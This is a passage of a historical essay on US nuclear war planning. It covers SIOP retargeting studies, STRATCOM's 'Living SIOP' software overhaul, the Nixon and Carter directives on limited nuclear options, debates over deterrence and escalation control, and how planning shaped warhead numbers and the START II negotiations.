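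Walker proposed a Pentagon committee that would define each new targeting idea and test it in a wargame or simulation before the planning staff worked it out in full operational detail. This would have produced better options but added another round of review. He conceded that officials might already be taking the limits into account. Because the relevant details were classified, his published study doesn't show how serious the problem was.

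### Changing targets during a nuclear war

Jackson asked when the United States might have to retarget weapons too urgently to wait for the next edition of the plan. He measured the time from the event that first required a change to the moment the weapon was ready to launch, including the president's decision, the preparation of orders and the crews' work. He found serious problems in only two of six situations, both in a general nuclear war.

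| Situation | Why targets might change | Condition of the planning organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal peacetime | Mainly because better air defenses put bombers at risk | Intact |
| Crisis | Intelligence finds new targets, or leaders want new options | Intact |
| Regional war | Leaders want options that nobody has prepared | Intact in the United States, though overseas bases may be attacked |
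| Limited Soviet nuclear attack | The response probably involves targets outside the loaded plan | Mostly intact |
| General war, first planned strikes | Weapons are lost, which leaves their targets uncovered | Possibly heavily damaged |
| General war, later strikes | Some targets have survived and others are newly discovered | Possibly heavily damaged |

The finding about the first four situations depends on the organizations that would do the work surviving. Jackson did not show that they could produce a good option within a given number of hours, and he acknowledged that he would need to know more about how planners built options outside the SIOP to judge possible improvements. His conclusion is compatible with Walker's, since a limited strike could be manageable because the headquarters was intact and still be difficult to plan well.

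In a general war, the main weakness was the planning staff. In peacetime it selected the targets, sorted them by the type of weapon to use, and grouped them into bomber flights or sets that a single missile could reach. If an attack destroyed the staff's headquarters, the United States might still have weapons and crews but no organization that could do this work. A duplicate headquarters would probably be on the enemy's target list too. Airborne command posts had a better chance of surviving at first, but they had limited room for data and computers and might not be able to keep flying for long.

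Jackson preferred to divide the work between the president's military staff and the weapon crews. The staff would learn to select and sort targets, using charts prepared in advance that related the range and location of weapons to their chances of success. Crews would then group the targets. Submarine crews could already work out which targets a missile's warheads could reach together, and bomber crews could plan their own flights from a list. Minuteman crews could group targets only by trial and error, but he considered that easy to fix. The resulting attacks would be less efficient than those the central staff planned.

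This arrangement still required a surviving president or lawful successor, some form of military command, and working communications, all of which Jackson assumed. He also wrote that the time Americans had spent studying what to do after the first planned strikes was an "infinitesimal fraction" of the time spent buying the forces and making sure the first order got through.

### The Living SIOP

In the autumn of 1992 the commander of U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM) commissioned the Strategic Planning Study, a review of the planning system, which dated from the 1960s and had grown to about 20 million lines of code. The study first examined what national leaders and military units needed, then assessed the existing system and compared alternatives. It was completed in October 1993 and recommended gradual modernization. STRATCOM's requirements document of December 1994 turned the recommendations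 into specifications.

The central idea was the "Living SIOP". Staff would use one of three procedures, depending on the size of the change, instead of always waiting for the next full edition. They would handle small changes in the target list through routine maintenance. They would revise the plan if the forces changed significantly or the plan had become inefficient. They would write a new plan only if there was a major change in guidance. STRATCOM and the Joint Staff would negotiate which procedure to use.

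The staff would also save time by keeping a "stable nucleus" of weapon assignments that had changed little from one plan to the next. Planners would carry these over and concentrate on the rest. The idea was plausible because most targets did not move. Jackson had observed a decade earlier that major airfields and factories take a long time to build, and that lists of such targets stay valid for years.

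Carrying assignments over can produce a worse plan than calculating a new one, as a variation on the earlier invented example shows. The best plan sent two weapons to target A, one to B and one to C. Suppose A closes and a minor new installation worth 2 points opens. The quickest repair is to send A's two weapons to the new target and leave the other assignments unchanged. The plan then destroys an expected 7.08 of the 11 available points. A fresh calculation would send one of those two weapons to B, which was worth 6 points, and raise the expected total to 8.04.

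| Plan after the change | Weapons on B (worth 6) | Weapons on C (worth 3) | Weapons on the new target (worth 2) | Expected value destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick repair | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7.08 |
| Fresh calculation | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8.04 |

One such repair may not matter, but hundreds could leave a plan far from the best use of the force. U.S. Strategic Command therefore required the new system to measure how much each change reduced the plan's efficiency and its success in meeting the objectives. The plan would be revised when these reductions became too large.

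The document also required the faster process to produce plans at least as good as before, measured by damage expectancy and other quality factors. It set no numerical minimum, because the results also depended on force size and guidance, neither of which the software controlled, so planners would compare each plan with past ones. The quality factors had no fixed weights or formula for combining them, since their importance would differ between a peacetime plan and a crisis option. This was reasonable, but it left no clear rule for how much quality a planner could give up for speed.

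### Planning for the unexpected

For adaptive planning, U.S. Strategic Command wanted to be able to build small nuclear options against new, changing or mobile threats anywhere in the world. Planners might also receive last-minute changes to national guidance, or entirely new guidance. They would then have to use the software in ways its designers had not imagined.

One answer was to move the rules out of the program code so that, where practicable, planners could edit them instead of waiting for programmers to rewrite the software. But an edited rule can affect every option built with it, so a mistake made in a hurry could spread quickly.

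Another aim was to run the same software, as far as possible, in STRATCOM's headquarters and in the airborne and ground-mobile command centers, so that planning could continue during a war. The backup arrangements in 1994 were much more cumbersome. If the main computers and their reserve both failed, planners, programmers and database specialists would have to take the latest tapes to another site, where they could do only part of the work.

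Claims about how quickly STRATCOM could plan depend on when the measurement starts and stops. The government redacted most of the time limits in the released document but left in the definitions.

| Type of planning | Measurement starts | Measurement stops | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate planning | Final national guidance arrives | Data are ready to load at the units | Preparatory changes to databases and software |
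| Maintenance of the SIOP | STRATCOM receives the change | Data are ready to load at the units | Preparatory changes to databases and software |
| Adaptive planning | National guidance arrives | The plan is complete | Approval, sending the plan to the forces, planning by the units, and preparatory changes |
| Support for regional commanders | Varies with the situation | STRATCOM finishes its own part | Cruise missile planning done elsewhere, and sending the plan |

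An adaptive plan could therefore meet its deadline before anyone had approved it or sent it to a crew. Comparing that time with the 18 months for a full plan would exaggerate the gain in speed, because the 18 months covered more of the process. A fair comparison would time both plans until the weapons were ready.

### How far the overhaul got

U.S. Strategic Command expected the main planning tools to be ready by fiscal year 2000 and the whole modernization to be finished by 2003. An undated page by the Federation of American Scientists, which studies nuclear weapons and security policy, describes progress up to the late 1990s. A team of more than 100 people was moving the system from a mainframe computer to a network of workstations, and had merged 24 databases into one. The time needed to develop a SIOP had fallen from 18 months to 15, and the goal was six months once the modernization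 was complete.

In July 1997 the Air Force tested the missile planning software during work on an actual SIOP. The main criteria were planning time and the percentage of field aborts. The software performed as required throughout, and users considered it a significant improvement on the old system, although the testers criticized its documents, error handling and complexity. This is good evidence that missile planning had improved, but weaker evidence about the whole plan, because the test did not cover bombers or the earlier selection of targets. The page's warm praise for the program office suggests that the 15-month figure may be the office's own. Even if the figure is correct, the program had saved three of the hoped-for twelve months.

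Adaptive planning for regional commanders was further behind. The U.S. Air Force's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2002), a request to Congress for research and development money, describes the existing procedures as "very manual" and unable to meet expected demand. STRATCOM was supposed to help these commanders plan attacks on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, using either nuclear or conventional arms. The Air Force asked for about $1.9 million for this work in fiscal year 2003, while operating and maintaining the planning system would cost about $48 million. It had spent nothing under the heading for this work in the previous two years.

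Officials have a reason to emphasize the current system's flaws in a budget request. Still, this request came almost ten years after STRATCOM began pursuing adaptive planning, and the work it describes as manual was among the most likely to be needed at short notice. Defense officials told GAO in 2012 that the planning process had stayed virtually unchanged since 1991, but they may have been describing its stages and not its speed. The Living SIOP kept the same basic tasks but was meant to avoid repeating them unnecessarily.

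### What software cannot speed up

A program can't assign a weapon to a target until planners know where the target is. U.S. Strategic Command expected arms reductions to shrink the list of Russian targets in the 1990s, but thought that more of the remaining weapons would be mobile and therefore harder to target. It warned that its intelligence computers would have to handle new targets as quickly as the planning system did. The problem would be much worse in a general war. Jackson highly doubted that the few critical parts of the reconnaissance network would survive for long. Soon after the war began, even a faster program would have to plan mostly from prewar knowledge of Soviet targets, with incomplete reports of which ones had been hit.

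Leaders also need time to decide. Jackson noted that President Kennedy and his advisers took about a week to choose a response in the Cuban missile crisis, with their headquarters and communications undamaged. How long leaders need depends partly on how closely they want to control the details. In the Korean War, Washington left most bombing decisions to commanders in the region, though it restricted two bomber groups to industrial targets and rejected a proposal for area attacks with incendiary bombs. In Vietnam, according to the American commander in the Pacific, officials at Tuesday lunches in the White House made the final choice of targets and also set the number of flights and often the tactics. Jackson expected leaders to be this closely involved in any regional war that involved nuclear weapons.

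Communications also limit how fast a plan can be changed. A launch order can be short only if the units already hold the details of the option. Otherwise someone has to send the missing data, possibly over damaged links. According to Jackson, every unit could store the details of known targets in peacetime, in case other weapons missed them, but targets discovered during the war would always add to the message traffic.

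Changing a plan also requires having a suitable weapon left to fire. Walker noted that most American missiles carried several warheads because this was the cheapest way to mount a large attack, but that flexible planning favored missiles with one. The targets that survive a first strike may be too scattered for one missile's warheads to reach them all. Jackson thought the single-warhead Minuteman II could be particularly valuable against such targets, but it was also the missile that nobody could retarget without entering the silo.

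## Did more flexible options strengthen deterrence?

Supporters of faster planning argue that it makes deterrence more credible, because an opponent may not believe a threat of total retaliation. Suppose the Soviet Union had destroyed a few American air bases, or used a few nuclear weapons against an American ally. If the president's only plan was an all-out strike, carrying it out would have brought an all-out strike on American cities in return. Soviet leaders might have expected him to hold back, so the threat might not have deterred the small attack. They would have found a threat of a smaller reply easier to believe, because the president would have risked less by ordering it. But he could order a smaller reply only if planners had already prepared it or could prepare it in time.

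This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the argument. Suppose a small attack would gain the Soviet Union 20 points. It would lose 1,000 points in an all-out retaliation, but its leaders think the chance of this is only 1 percent. The expected loss is 10 points, so the attack looks worthwhile. It would lose only 50 points in a limited reply, but if its leaders think the chance of this is 60 percent, the expected loss is 30 points, which is more than the attack would gain. The result depends on what Soviet leaders believe, so a limited option that they had never heard of, or did not expect to work, would not change their decision.

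### Kennedy's five options

SIOP-63, which took effect on 1 August 1962, was the first attempt to build flexible options into the war plan. McNamara hoped that sparing cities at first would give the Soviet Union a reason to do the same. The Joint Chiefs told the planning staff to separate attacks on military forces outside cities from attacks on cities, and to keep a reserve that could threaten cities later. The work took eight months. According to the National Security Archive, the five options and their variations allowed up to 4,000 courses of action.

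The plan was still enormous. The guidance required a 90 percent expectancy of severe damage to nuclear sites, and significant damage to 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. Planners assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area. The Air Force historians who described the work also recorded doubts about its purpose. Nobody could know whether Soviet leaders would accept McNamara's reasoning, and a nuclear war would probably wreck the communications that a selective response required.

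The basic design lasted until the mid-1970s. Burr (2005), in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, gives the size of each option in 1971:

| Option in 1971 | Targets | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike first | Nuclear forces outside cities, and high-level command centers | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Strike first | The same, plus other military forces outside cities | 3,500 | 2,200 |
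| Strike first | All of these, plus industry and nuclear forces in cities | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliate | Military forces outside cities, and high-level command centers | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliate | All of these, plus industry and nuclear forces in cities | 4,000 | 6,400 |

Even the smallest options used about three-quarters as many weapons as the largest. A president could also exclude a whole country, or the command centers in Moscow and Beijing, from attack. These choices might have spared many people, but no option was small enough to match an attack on a few bases.

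### Nixon's search for smaller strikes

Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, were first briefed on the nuclear war plan, the SIOP, a week after Nixon took office in January 1969. They thought its options were not credible as threats and not usable in the crises they expected. Kissinger began asking for smaller options, but the Joint Chiefs answered that the plan was fine and changing it would weaken it. When Kissinger visited the planners in Omaha in March 1970, their commander later reported that his staff had deliberately avoided discussing certain aspects of the SIOP. Kissinger told a colleague he was skeptical of supposedly limited options with an "enormous number of missiles".

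The Pentagon became more helpful in 1972, when a panel under its research director, John Foster, proposed dividing the nuclear war plan into major, selective and limited options. In August 1973 Kissinger urged the military to begin planning before Nixon had signed a directive. The director of the Joint Staff warned that the work could take two years, partly because planners did not know which targets to strike to do the most damage.

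In January 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM 242), which ordered a wide range of limited options meant to show an opponent that the United States was serious but wanted to exercise restraint. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, had already described parts of the policy to reporters, and it became known as the Schlesinger Doctrine. In April he issued guidance that covered the major and selected options in detail but the limited ones only in general terms. Burr suggests that plausible limited options were hard to devise.

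The first plan based on this guidance, SIOP-5, took effect in early 1976. A year later, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski told the new president, Jimmy Carter, that most of the options were still "massive in both direct and collateral damage". According to the National Security Archive, limited options became available in the late 1970s and early 1980s, about a decade after Nixon asked for them.

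An official assessment from the Carter years, published in Foreign Relations of the United States, credits NSDM 242 with setting the first single policy for using both long-range and shorter-range nuclear weapons, and with giving civilian leaders more opportunity to take part in planning. This improved control over the plan, but an opponent would not have noticed the improvement.

### Carter's directive

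Carter's review led to Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which he signed on 25 July 1980. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, was its main drafter. He thought options prepared in peacetime could never anticipate a real crisis, and he wanted a staff that could develop options as needed. He would have liked to abolish the SIOP. According to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012), he kept a section on prepared options so as not to "shock the SIOP people and SAC".

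PD-59 therefore required both prepared options and the ability to write new plans on short notice. Its architects expected new reconnaissance systems to find moving Soviet forces so that leaders could strike them, assess the damage and strike again, an approach they called "look-shoot-look". A draft that Odom and Welch sent to Brzezinski in *Nuclear Employment PD* (1980) also called for a larger reserve force, planning staffs in Washington and in every command with nuclear weapons, and at least two exercises a year involving national leaders.

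The Pentagon's October 1980 guidance added "building blocks", groups of targets that leaders could attack separately or combine into larger strikes. While officials were developing the idea, one Pentagon analyst asked how many options a president could be expected to understand, a problem that faster software would not have solved.

Carter lost the election less than two weeks after the guidance was approved, and Ronald Reagan replaced the directive in 1981. Odom later wrote that "little or nothing of consequence" was done to carry out the change. He had a personal stake, but Branch (1984), an Air Force missile officer, reached a similar conclusion in *Fighting a Long Nuclear War*. He found that American forces and plans still mainly suited a single retaliatory strike. The communications were designed to deliver one attack order reliably, and planners paid most attention to the first attack.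 He thought the new demands might have stretched the SIOP to its limit.

Brzezinski had been just as critical of the previous policy. In *The Carter Transformation of Our Strategic Doctrine*, a memorandum to Carter, Brzezinski (1980) called NSDM 242 "misconceived" and a "dead letter" for weapons programs, because it covered the use of existing weapons and not the purchase of new ones. He was arguing that Carter deserved credit for a major change, while Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, was telling the public that PD-59 was evolutionary. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American defense think tank, argues that Nixon's policy set the direction that every later administration accepted. The policy's survival shows that presidents of both parties wanted more options, though they may also have kept asking because planners had not fully delivered them.

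### Regional opponents

After the Cold War, planners turned their attention to smaller states that had or wanted nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Kristensen (1998), in *Nuclear Futures*, traced the change through declassified documents. In January 1991 Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, ordered the military to plan nuclear operations against such states. SIOP-93, which took effect in June 1992, was the first overall war plan to formally include states because they had or wanted these weapons.

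Adding targets was easier than developing the ability to plan quickly against them. A STRATCOM study in March 1992 found that important systems for processing target data did not work south of the equator. General Lee Butler, STRATCOM's first commander, proposed using generic targets and preparing a variety of nuclear and conventional responses, without specifying an enemy or scenario. An Air Force laboratory was developing software intended to revise limited options in less than 30 minutes. But in 2002 the Air Force still described its planning for regional commanders as "very manual".

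The original argument for limited options also fitted these opponents less well. The main reason to doubt an American threat against a regional state was that a president might not use any nuclear weapon when conventional forces would be enough. Fear of all-out retaliation mattered less, because no regional state could destroy the United States in return. Butler himself later called nuclear retaliation for a chemical or biological attack an "outmoded idea". He thought a conventional response would be more proportionate and would harm fewer civilians.

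Officials argued about this during the Nuclear Posture Review of 1993–94. Steven Fetter, a Pentagon adviser, doubted that nuclear weapons would do much to deter chemical or biological attacks. STRATCOM replied that the United States should keep every option open, including using nuclear weapons first, and that maintaining an arsenal and plans demonstrated its intent. The working group on the subject sided with STRATCOM.

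In April 1995 the United States repeated a promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unless they attacked in association with a nuclear power. By December the Joint Chiefs had updated a doctrine that endorsed planning strikes against countries such as Iran, Iraq and Libya. Kristensen argued that targeting these countries would give them a reason to acquire nuclear weapons. STRATCOM's supporters feared instead that deep American cuts might encourage opponents to match the smaller arsenal and allies to seek other means of defense. Neither side had a clear test of its claim, because governments have many reasons to seek or give up nuclear weapons.

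### Bargaining during a war

Limited options were also supposed to help end a war that deterrence had failed to prevent. A small strike would show resolve while leaving most of what the opponent valued intact. The attacker would then pause, with enough weapons in reserve to do much worse, and the opponent would have a reason to settle. In 1972 one of Kissinger's aides thought this might "stop the war quickly and at a low level of destruction".

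With prepared options alone, a president had to choose the closest match from a list. Fast retargeting under PD-59 would in principle have let him order a new strike in response to what Soviet forces did. Odom expected long gaps between strikes, because leaders would not want to waste scarce weapons and "days and weeks will pass as we try to locate worthy targets".

Bargaining also requires an opponent who can receive the message and order a halt. PD-59 made this harder by putting military command centers among the first targets. Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, asked who would be left to stop the fighting once American weapons had destroyed those centers. The draft directive would have partly addressed this problem by allowing American leaders to hold back attacks on the Soviet political control system for a long time. But Soviet political leaders who survived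 would still have needed working military communications to stop their forces.

Ashton Carter (1985) pointed out that flexible options also assume that leaders will know how much damage they have suffered, that their counterattack will turn out roughly as they intended, and that the enemy will recognize it as an appropriate reply. Walker's warning that small strikes are less predictable than large ones applies here too.

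### Would usable options make nuclear war more likely?

When PD-59 leaked in August 1980, Herbert Scoville, a former government official, warned that less fearsome options would "reduce the inhibitions" against using nuclear weapons. The historian Theodore Draper made the same argument against the Reagan administration's plans for a protracted nuclear war. He thought that treating some nuclear wars as more acceptable than others was already a step toward starting one. In 1973, some of Kissinger's advisers at the State Department had worried that flexible options would make officials overconfident about using nuclear escalation in many kinds of situations.

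Defenders replied that having only an all-out plan was more dangerous. Brzezinski argued that all-out war becomes more likely if it is the only kind a country can fight. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense, insisted that nobody could win a nuclear war and that the plans were meant to deter one. *Protracted Nuclear War* (2008), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says he wrote to 70 American and foreign publications to deny that the administration was planning to wage such a war.

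A limited option deters because an opponent thinks the president is more willing to use it, and unless the threat is a bluff, he is. Both sides relied on this effect, so their dispute is about whether the options prevent enough crises to make up for the extra danger in those that still happen. Suppose a country without limited options would face ten serious crises, each with a 1 percent chance of nuclear use, and that limited options would deter five of them but raise the chance to 3 percent in each of the others. The expected number of crises that turn nuclear would then rise from 0.10 to 0.15. If the chance rose only to 1.5 percent, the expected number would fall to 0.075. Nobody knows the real numbers, and neither side offered a way to estimate them.

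### Would an opponent recognize a limited strike?

In 1973 the head of Strategic Air Command, General John Meyer, doubted that the Soviets would regard an attack of more than a few missiles as limited, particularly in a crisis. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, warned that they might escalate because of a misunderstanding. But Kissinger thought Soviet leaders would "be looking for excuses not to escalate".

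NSDM 242 ordered an intelligence assessment of how the Soviet Union and China would react, which the CIA completed in August 1974. Burr reads the assessment as a sign of how little Americans knew about Soviet thinking. The analysts expected the Soviet Union to develop some ability to fight limited nuclear wars in Europe or against China, but thought it less likely to adopt the idea of limited intercontinental strikes. This makes Kissinger's hope more plausible for a strike on a battlefield than for one on Soviet territory.

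PD-59's drafters believed that Soviet leaders had a concept of victory in nuclear war and already had limited options of their own. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's leading adviser on the Soviet Union, thought the drafters were relying too much on Soviet military writings. He pointed out that a Soviet reader of American military writings could easily reach the same conclusion about the United States. Research after the Cold War supported him, finding that Soviet military leaders had believed neither side could win. Leaders who believed this had good reason to stop a war early, but they might still have mistaken the first few missiles for the start of an all-out attack.

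### Could leaders stay in control?

The best-known case against controlled nuclear war is a 1981 paper by the Australian strategist Desmond Ball. *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* argued that command systems would break down too soon. Airborne command posts could operate for only about three days before tired crews, a lack of engine oil and the probable loss of landing fields grounded them, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Strategist calls limited nuclear war 'nonsense'*. A year earlier, the International Institute for Strategic Studies had similarly judged that leaders were unlikely to keep full control beyond 50 to 100 nuclear explosions, according to the newspaper report *Doubts about nuclear war abilities*. The smallest American option in 1971 used more than thirty times that many weapons.

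Senior officials shared these doubts. A Pentagon study for Kissinger found that the national command centers could not both survive and do what a limited nuclear war required. General David Jones, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said in 1982 that he saw little chance of keeping a nuclear war limited, and that preparing for a protracted one could become a "bottomless pit".

Defenders of flexible options wanted to fix the command system. Carter ordered better communications and a new way of protecting the presidency under repeated attack, and Reagan made stronger command systems part of his modernization program in 1981. But Brzezinski admitted to Carter that, until the new system was ready, the United States probably could not ride out a well-designed attack on its command system and then carry out coordinated retaliation.

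These weaknesses matter most in a long war. A president might still control one small strike in the first hours, before either side had attacked the other's headquarters. In a study of retargeting, Jackson likewise assumed that a limited Soviet attack would leave the planning organizations mostly intact.

The risk of losing control also affects deterrence in opposing ways. An opponent who expects a small exchange to escalate out of control has another reason not to start one. But American leaders would have the same fear, and Ball thought it would deter them from ordering any nuclear strike, however limited. A threat of limited strikes would then be hard to believe for the same reason as a threat of all-out attack. Ball concluded that governments should pay more attention to conventional deterrence.

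### Would it look like preparation for a first strike?

Being able to find and destroy an opponent's missiles and command centers quickly helps a country retaliate, but it helps even more in a first strike. Shulman feared that PD-59's emphasis on leadership and command targets would make the Soviets feel more vulnerable. Stone warned that it would add to the pressure to fire on warning, before incoming missiles had landed.

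The secret part of PD-59 gave some support to this concern. It required prepared options for launching vulnerable American missiles on warning, although the policy was not to rely on doing so. Brown wanted the provision, while Odom and his colleague Jasper Welch considered it "operationally a very dangerous thing".

Defenders could point out that Carter's earlier strategy directive had rejected a disarming first strike. A government study finished around the start of 1972 had also found that American forces could not destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear force. Brown told NATO allies that realizing how many kinds of target were open to attack, including Soviet strategic forces, should make Soviet leaders stop and think.

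The defenders' reply became weaker as they got the accurate missiles they wanted. Schlesinger had argued in 1972 that limited strikes required missiles accurate enough to destroy protected nuclear targets. More of these missiles would have made a disarming strike more feasible, whatever the president intended. In interviews for an American study, former Soviet generals and defense officials said they had consistently feared an American first strike in a crisis, and had therefore believed for years that they needed an option to strike first themselves. Limited options may not have caused this fear, because the SIOP had always included options for striking first, but the interviews show that Soviet officers did not take American restraint for granted.

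The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) sees a similar danger today because other countries' command systems are becoming more vulnerable. A country that thinks it could lose its arsenal may take protective steps that lead to an arms race or an unauthorized war.

### What the history can show

Fred Iklé, who supervised the drafting of Reagan's plans for protracted war, said that "we have no empirical feedback on nuclear war". Deterrence is similarly hard to study because its successes are attacks that never happened. The Soviet Union did not launch a limited nuclear attack on the United States after limited options became available, but it had not launched one in the 1960s or early 1970s either, when the SIOP had no small options.

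This comparison is only weak evidence against the idea that the lack of options was an urgent danger, because much else was different. In the early 1970s the United States had nearly 13,000 shorter-range nuclear weapons overseas, so Soviet leaders could not assume that its only choices were surrender and the SIOP. They may also never have wanted to make a limited attack. In 1969 a senior CIA official called such an attack the "least likely contingency".

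The opponent's records would be better evidence. They would support the argument directly if they showed that leaders considered an attack and dropped it because they expected a limited nuclear reply. If leaders dropped it because they feared all-out war, the limited options may have added nothing. The finding that Soviet military leaders thought a nuclear war unwinnable fits either explanation.

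The dates also make it possible to separate the effect of announcing options from the effect of having them. Schlesinger described the new policy to reporters two years before SIOP-5 took effect, and even longer before planners had usable limited options. The memorandum that Odom and Welch drafted for Carter in 1980 recommended PD-59 partly because Brown could refer to it in statements "intended to complicate Soviet planning" before new weapons were fully deployed. Any deterrent effect the policy had in those years came mainly from what American officials said. A faster planning system would have added to deterrence only if Soviet leaders knew about it and believed that a president would use the options it produced.

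## Did better planning save weapons or help arms control?

Better planning can reduce the number of warheads needed to attack a given list of targets, but the arsenal gets smaller only if officials retire the spare warheads instead of assigning them to new targets. The American target list shrank sharply after the mid-1980s, but the number of warheads fell more slowly. During the 1990s, planners' calculations influenced how many warheads the United States was willing to give up in treaties with Russia.

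### How planning can save weapons

A single plan for all the services avoids accidental duplication. In the 1950s, separate commands had scheduled some targets for two or three strikes. Planners can also cover several neighboring installations with one aimpoint. Kristensen (2001), in *The Matrix of Deterrence*, examined six partly declassified studies of American forces from 1991 to 1996. Using a rule of thumb from the first study, he estimated that 6,000 warheads would be enough for 2,400 aimpoints covering 2,500 to 3,500 installations.

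The 6,000 warheads outnumber the 2,400 aimpoints mostly because some warheads would fail to arrive. The first study, the Phoenix Study, which Strategic Air Command (SAC) finished in September 1991, gave an example of 20 warheads for every eight aimpoints, or 2.5 each. It assumed that any warhead that arrived would do the required damage. If more reliable weapons or safer bases lowered the ratio to 2, the same aimpoints would need 4,800 warheads, a saving of 1,200. But better analysis can also show that planners have been too optimistic. In the earlier allocation example, allowing for failures that weapons share raised the requirement from nine weapons to twelve.

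Retargeting could save more weapons. In another invented example, a country wants to attack 100 targets, and each weapon has a 0.6 chance of destroying its target. If planners send two weapons to every target at the start, they use 200 and destroy 84 targets on average. If they send one to each and can see the results, they need to send a second weapon only to the 40 or so targets that survive. They then use about 140 weapons and still destroy 84 targets on average. This works only if reconnaissance and the remaining weapons survive long enough for a second attack. Jackson doubted that much of the reconnaissance network would survive that long, so a cautious government would not cut its force because of this calculation.

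Reducing the number of warheads needed may not reduce the number of missiles or submarines needed. As the target list became shorter but more spread out in the early 1990s, General Butler, STRATCOM's first commander, concluded that more launchers made more sense than more warheads, according to Clark and colleagues. Missiles with fewer warheads each are easier to match to scattered targets, but the country has to maintain more missiles to carry the same number of warheads.

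### What cancels the savings

For three decades the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff stayed out of decisions about how many weapons to buy, on principle. During the 1980s, officials came to think that the war plan was driving those decisions anyway. Clark and colleagues write that the separation contributed to "essentially unchallenged growth" in the number of targets and of weapons to cover them. Nobody was responsible for judging whether a new target was worth another warhead, so a warhead freed by better planning could go to the next target on the list.

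Higher damage goals have the same effect, since a small increase in the required probability of damage can add a weapon to every target. New options need extra weapons if a president might order them in addition to the main attack, or if planners want to keep the weapons assigned to them separate from it. In May 1994 STRATCOM took over preparing nuclear options for regional commanders, so its planners had more cases to cover just as the force was shrinking.

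Reserves can also make an agreement's cuts look larger than they are. American officials kept thousands of warheads in storage as a "hedge" in case Russia became hostile again. START II, a 1993 treaty, limited each side to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads. Kristensen calculated that after making those cuts, the United States would still have enough stored warheads to return to the 6,000 that the previous treaty allowed. Russia could keep a large reserve too. Much of the reduction would therefore have come from moving warheads from missiles and bombers into storage without destroying them.

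### The target list and the arsenal

Kristensen puts the number of targets in the SIOP at about 16,000 in the mid-1980s and 7,000 in 1991, and cites unofficial estimates of 2,500 to 3,000 about a decade later. Arkin and Norris report 12,000 American strategic warheads in 1985 and 8,000 in 1993. The arsenal peaked at 13,000 in 1987, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US Downsizes Its Nuclear-Weapon Ambitions*.

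| Period | Targets in the SIOP | Strategic warheads | Warheads per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1980s | About 16,000 | 12,000 (1985) | 0.75 |
| Early 1990s | About 7,000 (1991) | 8,000 (1993) | 1.1 |
| Around 2000 | 2,500 to 3,000 | 6,000 (treaty limit) | 2.0 to 2.4 |

The target list fell by more than half between the first two rows, while the number of warheads fell by a third, so there were more warheads per target. This is poor evidence about how efficiently planners used warheads, because removing a target does not always save one. If two factories share an aimpoint and planners drop one factory, they still need a weapon for the other. The sources may also count targets differently, and the warhead totals include weapons outside the plan. The table does show that a much shorter target list did not produce a proportionally smaller arsenal.

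The target list shrank because officials chose to attack fewer sites. Kristensen attributes its reduction to 7,000 to several years of review inside the Pentagon. A web page about SAC's 1991 study, also titled *The Phoenix Study*, reports that less than a year before the study, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered a drastic cut in the warheads assigned to attack options, and that the SIOP lost 2,500 targets. Software could help planners rework the plan after such policy decisions.

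### STRATCOM's preferred force

In June 1992 Presidents Bush and Yeltsin agreed to cut deployed strategic warheads about 40 percent below the 6,000 allowed by START I, the treaty signed a year earlier. STRATCOM then worked out which missiles, submarines and bombers the United States should keep. It held three conferences with the Air Force, Navy and Joint Staff that summer, compared possible forces with its projections of future targets, and briefed Cheney and General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, on 23 November. Clark and colleagues call the result the first unanimous position on future strategic forces in American history.

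STRATCOM considered fewer than 18 missile submarines undesirable and wanted their missiles to keep several warheads each. Kristensen argues that STRATCOM's studies strongly shaped START II. STRATCOM had examined some preliminary options before the June summit, but the presidents agreed on the ceiling before its main study began. The main study could therefore influence the mix of forces more than the total.

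The six studies covered a widening set of questions:

| Study | What it examined | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix Study, 1991 | How to turn a target list into a number of weapons | Missiles on land and at sea should carry the main burden, with bombers as backup |
| Briefing to Cheney, 1992 | Forces under the new ceiling | STRATCOM's "preferred" force |
| Sun City, 1993 | Nine possible forces | The preferred force was best |
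| Sun City Extended, 1994 | China and smaller hostile states | A direct conflict with China would need a major attack plan |
| White paper, September 1996 | Arms control after START II | Do not go below 2,000 to 2,500 warheads |
| Warfighter's Assessment, December 1996 | Deeper cuts under unchanged guidance | The mix of forces matters more as the total falls |

### How Sun City compared forces

Six of Sun City's nine options had 3,500 warheads, and three had far fewer. STRATCOM judged each option by how well it could threaten the expected targets, how flexibly planners could use it and how much it would cost. It also compared American and Russian forces by launchers, warheads, explosive power and ability to destroy hardened targets.

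Another measure, the stability index, compared striking first with waiting. For each choice, it added the damage a country would suffer to the damage it wanted to inflict but could not. For example, a country that struck first might suffer 60 points of damage and fall 20 points short of the damage it wanted to inflict, for a total of 80. If it waited, the figures might be 70 and 30, for a total of 100. Dividing 80 by 100 gives an index of 0.8. If the country made its missiles harder to destroy and reduced the total for waiting to 85, the index would rise to 0.94, because striking first would have less of an advantage. These numbers are invented, and STRATCOM's own formula may have been more complicated.

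According to Kristensen, neither the comparison with Russia nor the stability measures distinguished between the options at 3,500 warheads. The preferred force won on flexibility and capability, but STRATCOM had used that force, Option 1, as the baseline and given the others a "penalty for capability lost." Because STRATCOM took for granted that Option 1's capabilities were worth having, the scores could not show whether the country needed them. Sun City included the smaller forces mainly to show what shorter target lists would require.

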